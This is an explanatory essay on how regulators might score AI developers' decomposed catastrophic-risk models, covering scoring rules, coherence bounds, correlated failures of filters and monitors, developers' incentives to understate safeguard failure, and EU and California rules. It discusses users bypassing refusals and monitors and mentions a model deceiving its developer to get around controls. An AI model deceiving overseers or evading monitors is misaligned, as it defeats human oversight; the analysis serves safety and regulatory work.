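# Scoring the intermediate quantities of AI developers' catastrophic risk models

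## What developers would submit and how it would be scored

A decomposed risk model splits the chance of a catastrophe into the frequency of an early event and the conditional probability of each later step, which is its probability given that the earlier steps have happened. Engineers have built such models for nuclear reactors since the 1970s. Researchers now build them for the most capable AI systems, where the catastrophe might be a cyberattack that costs billions of dollars or an attack with a biological weapon. These models help estimate the frequency of a catastrophe that has never happened by using data on the early steps towards it, which may happen every week.

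A regulator could require AI developers to submit these models and then check the numbers against what happens. This works well for the early steps but poorly or not at all for the late ones, which often include the safeguards that a developer's safety claim depends on.

### A chain from event to harm

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) grew out of a workshop of 22 experts. It describes one current method, by Murray and colleagues, as combining three components: how often an initiating event occurs, how likely the chain of steps is to be completed, and how much harm results.

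In an invented example, a developer trains its AI model to refuse to help with hacking, but 200 times a year a user gets around the refusals and obtains serious help with an attack. One in twenty of those users launches the attack. The developer's response team tries to stop each attack by closing the account and warning the target, but fails 2% of the time. Of the attacks the team fails to stop, 0.5% do more than $1 billion of damage.

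| Step | Stated number | Events per year up to this step |
|---|---|---|
| A user obtains serious help with an attack | 200 per year | 200 |
| The user launches the attack | 0.05 | 10 |
| The response team fails to stop it | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| The damage exceeds $1 billion | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The last figure, 0.001 per year or one catastrophe per thousand years, is the catastrophe estimate, the model's final output. If such a catastrophe costs $2 billion on average, the expected loss is $2 million a year.

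The 200 cases of serious help are precursors, meaning events on the path to a catastrophe that can be counted even when no catastrophe follows. Their rate is a scorable quantity, because enough events will occur within the reporting period to confirm or contradict it. If the cases arise independently, the yearly count will usually fall within about 30 of the true rate, so by December the count would clearly contradict a stated rate of 100. The 2% is a safeguard failure probability, the chance that a protective measure does not stop the chain. It is an unscorable quantity, meaning that too few events, or none, will be observed to test it. If the developer wrote 0.2% instead, the catastrophe estimate would drop to one in ten thousand years. With ten attacks a year, the chance of seeing no failures is 82% if the true figure is 2% and 98% if it is 0.2%, so a year without failures would be only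 weak evidence for the lower figure.

### Scoring rules and what they reward

A proper scoring rule is a formula that rewards forecasts after the outcome is known, so that a forecaster who cares only about the score does best by reporting the true belief. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, credits the idea to Brier (1950) and to Gneiting and Raftery (2007). *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, defines the strict version: a rule $S$ is strictly proper if a forecaster who believes $q$ expects a lower score from every other report $p$. Written out over the possible outcomes $y$, that is

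$$\sum_y q(y)\,S(p,y) \;<\; \sum_y q(y)\,S(q,y) \quad \text{for every } p \neq q.$$

Here a higher score is better. The two best-known rules usually appear as penalties, where lower is better. For an event with outcome $o$ (1 if it happens, 0 if not) and a stated probability $p$, they are

$$\text{Brier: } (o-p)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Logarithmic: } -\,o\ln p-(1-o)\ln(1-p).$$

A forecaster's overall Brier score is the mean over many events. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives that formula and lists the logarithmic rule as proper too, under the name cross entropy. The proof for the Brier score takes two lines. A forecaster who believes $q$ and reports $p$ expects a penalty of

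$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$$
$$=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The second term does not depend on what the developer reports, and the first is zero only at $p=q$. The logarithmic rule also applies to precursor counts. The developer states a probability for each possible yearly count, and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the count that occurred.

The guarantee holds only on average, and it is weak for rare failures. Suppose again that the response team faces ten attacks a year, with a true failure rate of 2%. Stating 0.2% raises the developer's expected Brier penalty by less than 2%. It raises the expected logarithmic penalty by about 29%, which is a reason to prefer the logarithmic rule for small probabilities. Under either rule, though, the developer scores better by stating 0.2% than by stating 2% in every year without a failure, which is about four years in five.

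Steps further down the chain may get no score, because an outcome can test a conditional probability only when the condition occurs. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) covers a related problem, in which a forecaster predicts the outcomes of several possible actions, only one of which is then taken. A developer's claim about a step that no attack reaches is much like a prediction about an action that nobody took. The paper calls a scoring rule observationally proper if it rewards accuracy about the case that arises and counterfactually proper if it rewards accuracy about the cases that don't, and a rule can have the first property without the second.

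### Coherence, and the question it raises

A set of stated probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. Suppose a developer states that its input filter misses 4% of dangerous requests, that its monitor misses 10% of those the filter missed, and that 1% of dangerous requests get past both. The first two figures imply that only 0.4% get past both, so the set is incoherent and at least one figure has to change. The laws of probability don't determine which one, since the developer could restore coherence either by lowering the 1% figure to 0.4% or by raising the monitor's miss rate to 25%.

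The monitor's 10% also has to be a conditional figure: the share it misses of the requests that the filter has already missed. A monitor may miss very few requests overall and still miss most of these, because the same disguise can get a request past both safeguards. Such shared-cause failures make it more likely that both safeguards fail together than if they failed independently. A developer that multiplied two separately measured failure rates would be assuming independence, and its numbers would be coherent but possibly far too low.

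Under the proposal, a developer submits the whole chain, with each step defined precisely enough for an outsider to count it. At the end of the period, the regulator scores the numbers that events have tested, and it requires the full set to be coherent throughout. The hope is that honest numbers for the steps that can be scored will constrain the rest.

In a simple chain like the one above, a developer can report precursor rates honestly and still overstate its safeguards. It could truthfully report 200 precursors, enter an overly optimistic 0.2% for the response team, and multiply correctly. Once the model includes other observed totals, coherence does impose some bounds, but their practical value depends on how tight they are.

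The incentive to do this is easy to write down. Suppose that lowering a stated probability by $d$ is worth $gd$ to the developer, in easier approval or lighter conditions, and that the regulator charges $k$ per Brier point on a number that events test $n$ times a year. The developer's best choice is to shade the number by

$$d=\frac{g}{2nk},$$

or all the way to zero if that is smaller. With $n=200$ a moderate charge keeps the shading small. As $n$ approaches zero, no affordable charge does. Real developers also care about reputation and legal exposure, which the formula leaves out, but neither depends on the score.

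### Where the idea comes from

None of the texts below sets out this scheme in full. The parts come from three literatures.

The chain comes from safety engineering. Jackson and colleagues trace it to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. An event tree works forwards from an initial fault, branching wherever a safety system might work or fail. The invented chain above is a single path through an event tree.

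Writers on AI risk used the same arithmetic, at first with no events to check it against. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) assigned conditional probabilities to the premises of a multi-step argument and arrived at a probability of more than 10% for an existential catastrophe by 2070. It also warned that the answer can depend on the number of premises, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the product. A developer that wants a low number could exploit this by listing more safeguards. If ten safeguards each have a 50% chance of failing and are treated as independent, the probability that all of them fail is less than one in a thousand. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* called for a numerical risk tolerance, from which developers would derive capability thresholds and matching targets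 for their safeguards. It suggested that developers were already underestimating risk, as one would expect in a race.

The third part is payment for honest estimates. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a mandatory government indemnity programme in which AI developers pay fees based on risk. The risk estimates would come from a survey of experts, including the developers, with rewards set by the Bayesian Truth Serum. This mechanism scores each answer against the other respondents' answers, so it can reward estimates of catastrophic risk without a catastrophe to test them. Other proposals would score forecasts of intermediate events against what actually happens.

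### What the law requires in late 2026

European rules come closest to requiring such a model. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Its signatories commit to modelling each systemic risk with "at least state-of-the-art" methods (Measure 3.3) and to estimating the probability and severity of harm (Measure 3.4). The estimate may be a probability distribution, but a label such as "moderate" is enough. Jackson and colleagues say there is no agreement on what the state of the art is, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that the wider field also lacks a stable scientific consensus.

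Measure 7.3, which matters more for safeguards, covers the report that a developer sends to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market. The report must include the results of the risk modelling, the estimates, and a comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk with the model's capabilities fully drawn out. If a developer gives both risks as numbers, their ratio approximates the claimed combined effect of the safeguards. The Code does not score that claim, but two of its provisions are steps towards scoring. Developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and those forecasts can later be checked against what happened. They must also apply a safety margin that takes account of, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", although the Code gives no formula for doing so.

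The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these developers since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Precursor counts may also become easier to obtain. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the Office met with signatories in July and presented ways that data on the use of released models can inform risk assessment. The pool of forecasters would be small, however. The chairs who led the Code's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these obligations, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code's text.

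California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but it does not require probabilities. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm, but one is a precursor, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. From January 2027 the Office will publish yearly figures on incidents, anonymised and aggregated, so outsiders will not be able to compare a company's forecasts with its record.

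SB 53 also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management, which could in principle cover an overstated safeguard. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer could probably defend a number that no event had ever tested. New York and Illinois also have frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California is still deciding how to implement SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). Neither the EU Code nor SB 53 scores a developer's risk numbers against events.

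### Validating a model in parts

A regulator that wanted to score these models would have few tools for doing so. Participants in the workshop behind the paper by Jackson and colleagues put validation and updating among the least developed parts of the field. The usual test of a risk model compares its predictions with past outcomes, as insurers compare flood models with flood records. But the catastrophes in AI risk models have not occurred, and according to the paper, the near misses and precursors that might stand in for them are poorly documented. Participants also worried that developers publicise favourable results and leave out failures. Scoring the measurable quantities therefore depends on someone other than the developer being able to check the counts.

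One of the two partial remedies the paper discusses is to test the model's internal behaviour, for instance by varying an input and measuring how much the output changes. Jackson and colleagues concede that good results do not guarantee that the model represents real risk accurately. The test also reveals little about a simple chain of multiplied factors, because a tenfold change in any factor changes the answer tenfold, whether that factor is a well-counted precursor rate or a guess about a safeguard. Another weakness is that most current risk models treat all their parameters as independent, although an AI model that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others. A risk model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated.

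The other remedy is to validate the risk model in parts, by running experiments on single steps instead of waiting for events. Developers and evaluators already run uplift studies, which measure how much an AI model helps people, such as novice hackers with unrestricted access to it, perform a dangerous task. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results with the risk model's estimate for the same step before using them as inputs. This helps the proposal because an experiment can provide hundreds of trials of a step that otherwise happens ten times a year. In the invented case, staged attacks could test the 2% estimate for the response team. The result would hold only for the kinds of attackers that the testers thought to imitate, and no experiment could show how often an attack that gets through does $1 billion of damage.

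## A worked example of what coherence rules out

A developer that wants a lower catastrophe estimate will change its estimates for the steps that neither events nor experiments can check. Suppose users get past a developer's input filter 200 times a year and obtain help with a dangerous attack. A monitor that reviews conversations afterwards misses 10% of these cases. Of the users it misses, 1% complete the attack, and 5% of completed attacks are catastrophic. These invented figures multiply to 0.01 catastrophes a year, or one per century.

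Now the developer changes the third number from 1% to 0.01%. It might explain that its AI model has learned to leave out the one detail the attack depends on, so hardly anyone who escapes the monitor can finish it.

| Step | 1% report | Events per year | 0.01% report | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets past the filter | 200 per year | 200 | 200 per year | 200 |
| The monitor misses the case | 10% | 20 | 10% | 20 |
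| The actor completes the attack | 1% | 0.2 | 0.01% | 0.002 |
| The completed attack is catastrophic | 5% | 0.01 | 5% | 0.0001 |

The new estimate is one catastrophe in ten thousand years. Both reports are coherent and give the same figure of 200 bypasses a year, so the developer gets the same precursor score with either report, however many bypasses occur that year.

### How long events would take to separate the reports

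The regulator could try to score the completed attacks as well. If completions arrive independently, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-0.2T}$ under the 1% report and $e^{-0.002T}$ under the 0.01% report. The ratio of these two chances measures how strongly a clean record favours the lower figure. For a ratio of 20, which would move an undecided observer from even odds to 20 to 1,

$$\frac{e^{-0.002T}}{e^{-0.2T}}=e^{0.198T}=20, \qquad T=\frac{\ln 20}{0.198}\approx 15 \text{ years}.$$

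Waiting for catastrophes themselves would take about 300 years, and by then the developer would have replaced the AI model, the filter and the monitor many times.

A completed attack would be much more informative than a year without one. A single completed attack in the first year would favour the 1% report by about 82 to 1, so a developer that understates this number runs a risk. But if the true figure is 1%, 82% of years will still pass without a completed attack.

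This assumes that somebody notices the completed attacks. Attacks that reach this step are the ones the monitor missed, so they are the least likely to be counted. If outsiders learn of only one completed attack in five, the 15 years become 76.

The same difficulty affects the precursor count. Suppose the developer knows only about the bypasses that its monitor caught, 180 in a year. That count fits both 200 bypasses with a 10% miss rate and 360 bypasses with a 50% miss rate. In the second case, the monitor missed 180 bypasses instead of 20, so the catastrophe estimate should be nine times higher. Reviewers could tell which is right by reading a random sample of all traffic, though the sample would have to be large because dangerous requests are rare. Without some such check, the only precursor they can score against events is the *detected* bypass.

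### A ceiling without a floor

The example is a case of a general result. Let $B$ be the precursor and $C$ the catastrophe, and suppose that $C$ cannot happen without $B$. Then $P(C)=P(B)\,P(C\mid B)$, and since the conditional probability can be anything from zero to one,

$$0 \le P(C) \le P(B).$$

Scoring $P(B)$ perfectly therefore puts an upper limit on the catastrophe estimate but no useful lower limit. For yearly rates the upper limit is very loose, since 200 bypasses a year are coherent with anything up to 200 catastrophes a year. If events also confirmed the rate of completed attacks, the upper limit would drop to a useful 0.2 a year. The lower limit would still be zero, so coherence would not stop a developer from understating its risk.

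Even the upper limit holds only if every catastrophe passes through the precursor. Someone who steals the AI model's weights can run it privately without the filter. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky lists this among the usual faults of multi-step estimates. People multiply the probabilities of the stages along one path and forget that other paths may lead to the same outcome.

The mathematics behind the result comes from Bruno de Finetti, who treated a probability as a price. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.3 will buy or sell, for 0.3, a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A set of prices is coherent if no combination of trades at those prices guarantees a loss. Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023), in *Constriction for sets of probabilities*, write the condition for events $A_1,\dots,A_n$ as

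$$\sup_{\omega}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\bigl[I_{A_i}(\omega)-P(A_i)\bigr]\ \ge\ 0 \quad\text{for all stakes } c_1,\dots,c_n,$$

where $\omega$ runs over the possible outcomes and $I_{A_i}$ is 1 if $A_i$ happens and 0 if it does not. In words, whatever the stakes, at least one outcome leaves the bettor no worse off.

Suppose a developer prices the precursor at 0.3 and the catastrophe at 0.4. An opponent sells it the catastrophe ticket for 0.4 and buys the precursor ticket from it for 0.3. The developer is down 0.1 and can never win it back, because whenever the catastrophe ticket pays, the developer has to pay out on the precursor ticket. Suppose instead that it prices the catastrophe at zero. An opponent can take the catastrophe ticket for nothing, and the developer loses if a catastrophe comes and breaks even if none does. That price may be foolish, but it is coherent because it doesn't guarantee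 a loss.

According to Capotorti, Lad and Sanfilippo (2017), in *Reassessing Accuracy Rates of Median Decisions*, de Finetti first described the relevant theorem in lectures in Paris, published in 1937, and later called it the fundamental theorem of probability. It concerns someone who has stated coherent probabilities for some events and considers one more. In Caprio and Seidenfeld's version, if the new event is a linear combination of the old ones, its probability is already determined. Otherwise the person may coherently choose any value in a closed interval $[p',p'']$. They add that the interval can be an "illusory restriction", as when it runs from 0 to 1. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) gives a closely related form of the theorem, in which a set of stated probabilities is coherent exactly when it extends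 to a finitely additive probability on all the events in question, meaning one in which the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. A developer with coherent precursor numbers can therefore always assign coherent probabilities to the rest of the model's events.

Capotorti and colleagues show how to compute the interval. Two events have probabilities 0.7 and 0.2, and we want the probability that they agree, meaning that both happen or neither does. The probabilities of the four possible combinations must add up to 1 and reproduce the 0.7 and the 0.2, so the only free quantity is the probability $x$ that both happen, which can be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The probability of agreement is $0.1+2x$, so it can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. The same method works for more events, with a computer finding the two ends of the interval by linear programming.

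Applied to a risk model, the method explains why the lower limit on the catastrophe estimate stays at zero. However many events the regulator scores, zero is always a coherent estimate if the year could still end without a catastrophe no matter how those events turn out. Any distribution over the scored events that fits the stated numbers can be extended by putting all the probability within each pattern of outcomes on the case where no catastrophe follows, which leaves the scored numbers unchanged. To force the estimate above zero, the regulator would need to score a pattern of events that guarantees a catastrophe. Such a pattern can't be more common than catastrophes are, so there would be too few cases to score.

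De Finetti gave no rule for choosing a value inside the interval. Caprio and Seidenfeld read him as saying that a person should think hard enough to arrive at a value. They prove that choosing one narrows the bounds on the event's probability even though nobody has collected any evidence. A developer that writes 0.0001 where coherence allowed anything from zero upwards has likewise made its estimate more precise without collecting evidence.

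### Two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time

The monitor's 10% miss rate raises a similar problem if the developer measured it on all dangerous requests instead of only those that got past the filter. Suppose there are 2,000 dangerous requests a year. The filter misses 10% of them, and the monitor, tested separately on the same kind of traffic, also misses 10%.

The mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who had invited de Finetti to Paris, derived the limits on what two such figures imply about joint failure. For failure rates $a$ and $b$,

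$$\max(0,\;a+b-1)\ \le\ P(\text{both fail})\ \le\ \min(a,b).$$

With $a=b=0.1$, joint failure can range from 0, if the monitor catches everything the filter lets through, to 10%, if both miss exactly the same requests and the monitor adds nothing. Independence gives 1%, or the 20 missed cases a year in the table. If the other steps stay as they are in the 1% report, the Fréchet bounds allow 0 to 200 missed cases and 0 to 0.1 catastrophes a year. The developer's estimate of 0.01 catastrophes a year is therefore coherent, as is an estimate ten times higher.

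Adding safeguards widens the gap between the probability that they all fail if failures are independent and the probability if failures always coincide. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The probability that all ten fail together is $10^{-10}$ if the failures are independent and 0.1 if they always coincide. They then compare seven real techniques for aligning AI systems against seven ways such techniques can fail, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes. Their analysis is theoretical, so it gives a reason to distrust $10^{-10}$ but doesn't provide an alternative estimate.

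Software engineers met this problem decades ago, when they hoped to build very reliable systems by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program from one specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. The researchers ran each version on a million random inputs. Twenty-three versions succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But multiple versions failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work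 alone.

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) show how much can depend on assuming that failures are independent. They consider three voting versions of a program, each of which runs once a second and fails once in a million executions. If the failures are independent, the probability that the system fails during a one-hour mission is about $10^{-8}$. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 0 to about $10^{-2}$. Independence is also hard to test, because a very low system failure rate requires joint failures to be just as rare. For a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour mission, they calculate that testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

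If the filter and the monitor are both language models, there is more direct evidence that they may fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors coincide more when the models are individually accurate and when they come from the same developer, which is likely to be true of a company's own filter and monitor. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a test question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. Exam questions are very different from disguised requests for help with an attack, so these figures can't replace the monitor's 10%, but they make independence a poor default assumption.

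Joint failure at these rates can at least be measured. A tester who sends 1,000 dangerous requests through both safeguards should see about 10 get past both if the failures are independent, and about 100 if they overlap completely. A developer that just multiplies two separate 10% figures is assuming independence without running this test.

### When coherence does bind

Coherence constrains the estimates more when the scored events overlap. Suppose that in the same staged test the filter misses 10% of requests, the monitor misses 10%, and at least one of them misses 16%. The joint failure rate must then be $0.10+0.10-0.16=0.04$, which is the determined case in de Finetti's theorem. The monitor now misses 80 cases a year instead of 20, and the catastrophe estimate rises from 0.01 to 0.04. A developer that had assumed independence must correct its joint failure rate. But the test does not measure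 the completion rate, so the developer can still return the catastrophe estimate to 0.01 by lowering its completion rate estimate from 1% to 0.25%.

Totals from outside the company can work the same way. If investigators reliably counted 20 actors a year whom the monitor had missed, and five completed attacks a year by those actors, the completion rate would have to be about 25%. Counts like these are realistic for common harms such as fraud, but for attacks that might cause a catastrophe, the totals are usually too small to help.

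If two safeguards' failure rates add up to more than one, the safeguards must also sometimes fail together. For example, if skilled attackers get past the filter 70% of the time and past the monitor 60% of the time, then by the Fréchet bound they get past both at least 30% of the time. With $k$ safeguards, the lower limit is the sum of the failure rates minus $k-1$, so ten safeguards must fail more than 90% of the time on average before coherence guarantees that all ten sometimes fail together. A developer with ten mediocre safeguards can therefore claim almost complete protection without contradicting itself.

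### What the developer gains by misreporting

The incentive takes only a few lines of algebra. Let $p$ be the developer's honest probability that a precursor occurs in some period, $r$ the probability it reports, and $q$ the reported probability that a catastrophe follows. Under a Brier score with weight $s$, the developer loses $s(r-p)^2$ on average by reporting $r$ instead of $p$. It also loses $h$ for each unit of the catastrophe estimate $rq$, through higher fees, delays or stricter conditions. Its total loss is

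$$L(r,q)=s(r-p)^2+h\,r\,q.$$

If the developer chooses both numbers, it can do no better than to report $r=p$ and $q=0$, because neither term can be negative and this choice makes both zero. The precursor forecast is then honest, but the catastrophe estimate is worthless. A real developer would probably report a small number instead of zero, since readers would question a zero, but no score would penalize it for reporting zero.

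Suppose the regulator now fixes $q$. The developer can lower the estimate only through $r$, so it shades the scored number by the same formula as before, now with a gain of $hq$ per unit and a penalty weight of $s$:

$$r=p-\frac{hq}{2s},$$

or zero if that is negative. With $p=0.3$, $q=0.1$ and $s=h=1$, the developer reports 0.25. It gives up 0.0025 on the score and saves 0.005 on the estimate. Taking the unscored number out of the developer's hands has moved the temptation to the scored one.

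This is still an improvement, because the regulator can influence the scored number. Raising $s$ to 10 brings the report up to 0.295. But if the stakes rise faster than the penalty, the developer will accept a bad score. With $s=1$, it reports zero once $h$ reaches 6. Events also expose the shading, and the more events there are, the faster this happens. If each forecast covers one week, it takes about nine years on average for the record to favour 0.3 over 0.25 by 20 to 1. If precursors arrive 200 times a year and the developer shades the rate by the same one-sixth, it takes about one year.

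Researchers have separately studied forecasters who have a stake in the decision. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) gives the example of a mayor who asks about the chance of rain before choosing between the park and a banquet hall, and a forecaster related to the hall's owner. He proves that a payment rule rewards honesty here only if it deducts whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. An ordinary scoring rule doesn't deduct this gain, so it can't prevent misreporting in general. Keeping the decision rule secret reduces the temptation to misreport but doesn't remove it.

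If the decision maker knows the forecaster's stake only to within some margin, the method no longer guarantees honesty, but Boutilier shows that a sufficiently curved scoring function limits how far the report can differ from the forecaster's actual belief. For the developer, the deduction would cancel the benefit of reporting a low catastrophe estimate. A regulator could attempt this for $r$ if it knew $h$, but not for $q$, because the payment depends on an outcome and $q$ has no outcome to observe.

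A more recent result suggests that the obstacle doesn't lie in the choice of scoring rule. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) asks when a regulator can design licences so that every compliant AI provider chooses to enter the market and every non-compliant one chooses to stay out. Each provider knows things about its system that the regulator does not, and the value of a licence can depend only on evidence the regulator sees. Singh and colleagues prove that such licences exist only if the kinds of evidence that non-compliant providers generate form a closed, convex set. Convexity means that mixing two non-compliant systems never produces evidence that looks compliant. Otherwise a provider could route some users to one non-compliant system and the rest to another, and pass because the combined evidence looks compliant. They warn that checklists of several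 requirements typically break this condition.

When a step can't be scored, a developer whose true completion rate is 1% produces nearly the same evidence in most years as one whose rate is 0.01%, so licences that depend on that evidence will treat the two developers nearly alike.

### Rewarding only what can be measured

Economists know this problem from the workplace. In Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test did not measure. The paper asks how strongly an employer should reward the measurable task when the other one matters too. Its answer for the best rate of reward $\alpha_1$ on the measurable task is

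$$\alpha_1=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma_1^2\,\bigl(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22}\bigr)}.$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measurable and the unmeasurable task. The $C$ terms describe how the worker's costs change with effort, and $C_{12}$ is positive if effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly. The worker's aversion to risk is $r$, and $\sigma_1^2$ is the noise in the measurement. Because of the subtraction in the numerator, the reward for the measured task should be weaker the more the two tasks compete for the worker's attention and the more valuable the unmeasured task is. The right reward can even be negative.

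In a second example, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure the builder's punctuality but not the builder's care. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if the job is worthless without care, the best contract of the kind they study pays a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

A developer's risk team also has a measurable task, forecasting precursors, and an unmeasurable one, working out how safeguards behave in the late steps. If only the precursor forecasts earn a reward, the team has reason to spend most of its hours and assign its best people to them. The final estimate could then be poor without anyone having lied. The analogy is inexact because the economists' worker chooses where to spend effort, while the developer in the algebra above chooses what to report.

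The two problems also conflict, because a heavy penalty on precursor errors keeps the developer from shading a scored number but draws effort away from the unscored ones. The paper proposes giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another, which for a risk model would mean having someone other than the developer estimate the late steps.

### What a detailed model is still good for

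The best reply to all this is that a detailed model exposes its assumptions even where nobody can score them. A developer that submits the whole chain, instead of only the figure 0.0001, has to write 0.01% beside the words "the actor completes the attack" and explain where the number came from, which gives critics something to dispute.

Jeff Kaufman defended staged estimates on similar grounds after Yudkowsky attacked his estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman argued in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that someone estimating something large and uncertain has little to go on, and that building a staged model makes them think through the steps. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, a reader quotes a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who remembered its top forecasters using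 the method all the time. Those forecasters were answering questions whose outcomes would later become known, but the late steps of a catastrophe model have no such outcomes.

Yudkowsky's main complaint about staged estimates is that people who estimate a late step fail to imagine fully that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose that 180 of the 200 users who get past the filter are novices who never complete an attack, and 20 are experts who complete one 2% of the time. The completion rate among all 200 is 0.2%. But the monitor misses only 9 of the novices and 11 of the experts, so the rate among the 20 it misses is 1.1%, more than five times higher. A developer that studied ordinary users and entered 0.2% would get a badly wrong answer from a coherent model. A reviewer who can see the step can ask whether the rate describes ordinary users or the users the monitor misses.

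A reviewer can check a risk model more easily if it includes a scenario as well as a number. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) recommend pairing estimates with "thick" scenarios, which detail the causes of the harm and what might stop it, and keeping the scenario writers independent of the people who judge how likely the scenarios are. If the developer justifies its 0.01% estimate by saying that its AI model leaves out one crucial detail, a specialist can check whether the attacker could find that detail in a textbook or get it from another company's AI model.

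Criticism of this kind still needs evidence. How to characterise the effectiveness of AI controls is an open problem according to Ziosi and colleagues, and many controls have no sustained record of use. A reviewer who believes 1% and a developer who believes 0.01% may both be guessing, but once a figure is stated, anyone can work out how much testing would support it. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of actors succeed takes about 300 staged attempts with no successes. Showing the same for 0.01% takes about 30,000, so a developer that had run only 300 could not support that figure.

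## A published safety case for safeguards against misuse

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is probably the fullest published example of what a developer might submit. In it, a hypothetical developer tries to show that its AI assistant, with safeguards on, adds less expected harm than some threshold. A developer can measure how well its safeguards work but still has to guess how attackers will respond to them, and the paper's model includes both the measurements and the guesses.

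The argument covers only novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts as one novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer has to argue separately that the assistant can't raise the risk much in any other way, for example by helping experts. It supports this with expert assessment of tests of the assistant's capabilities.

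### From testers' time to expected harm

Specialists in the threat first write a set of harmful requests representative of those an attacker would need to make. The developer then pays a red team to try to get the safeguarded assistant to answer them. A grader marks each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards). Each tester's results form a curve of requests answered against time spent.

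The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time on the other safeguards. It tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long a banned user would need to regain access. The developer then combines the curves and extends them to cover longer efforts.

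The model treats a safeguard as a delay. Each attacker is willing to spend only so much time, so a longer task means that more attackers give up before they finish. Four equations turn the delay into expected harm:

$$U(A_{\text{post}})=R(A_{\text{post}})-R(A_{\text{none}})$$
$$R(A_{\text{none}})=aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$
$$R(A_{\text{post}})=aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$
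$$p_{\text{post}}\bigl(r/Q+E(r)\bigr)=p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)\quad\text{for every } r$$

$A_{\text{none}}$ stands for a world without the assistant, $A_{\text{pre}}$ for one with an unguarded assistant, and $A_{\text{post}}$ for one with the guarded assistant. $R$ is the expected harm per year in each world, and $U$, the uplift, is the harm that the guarded assistant adds. $a$ is the expected number of attempts per year, and $D$ is the expected damage from a successful one. $T$ is the time an attacker will spend, with probability density $f_T(t)$. $p_{\text{none}}(t)$, $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ are the probabilities that an attempt succeeds after time $t$ in each world.

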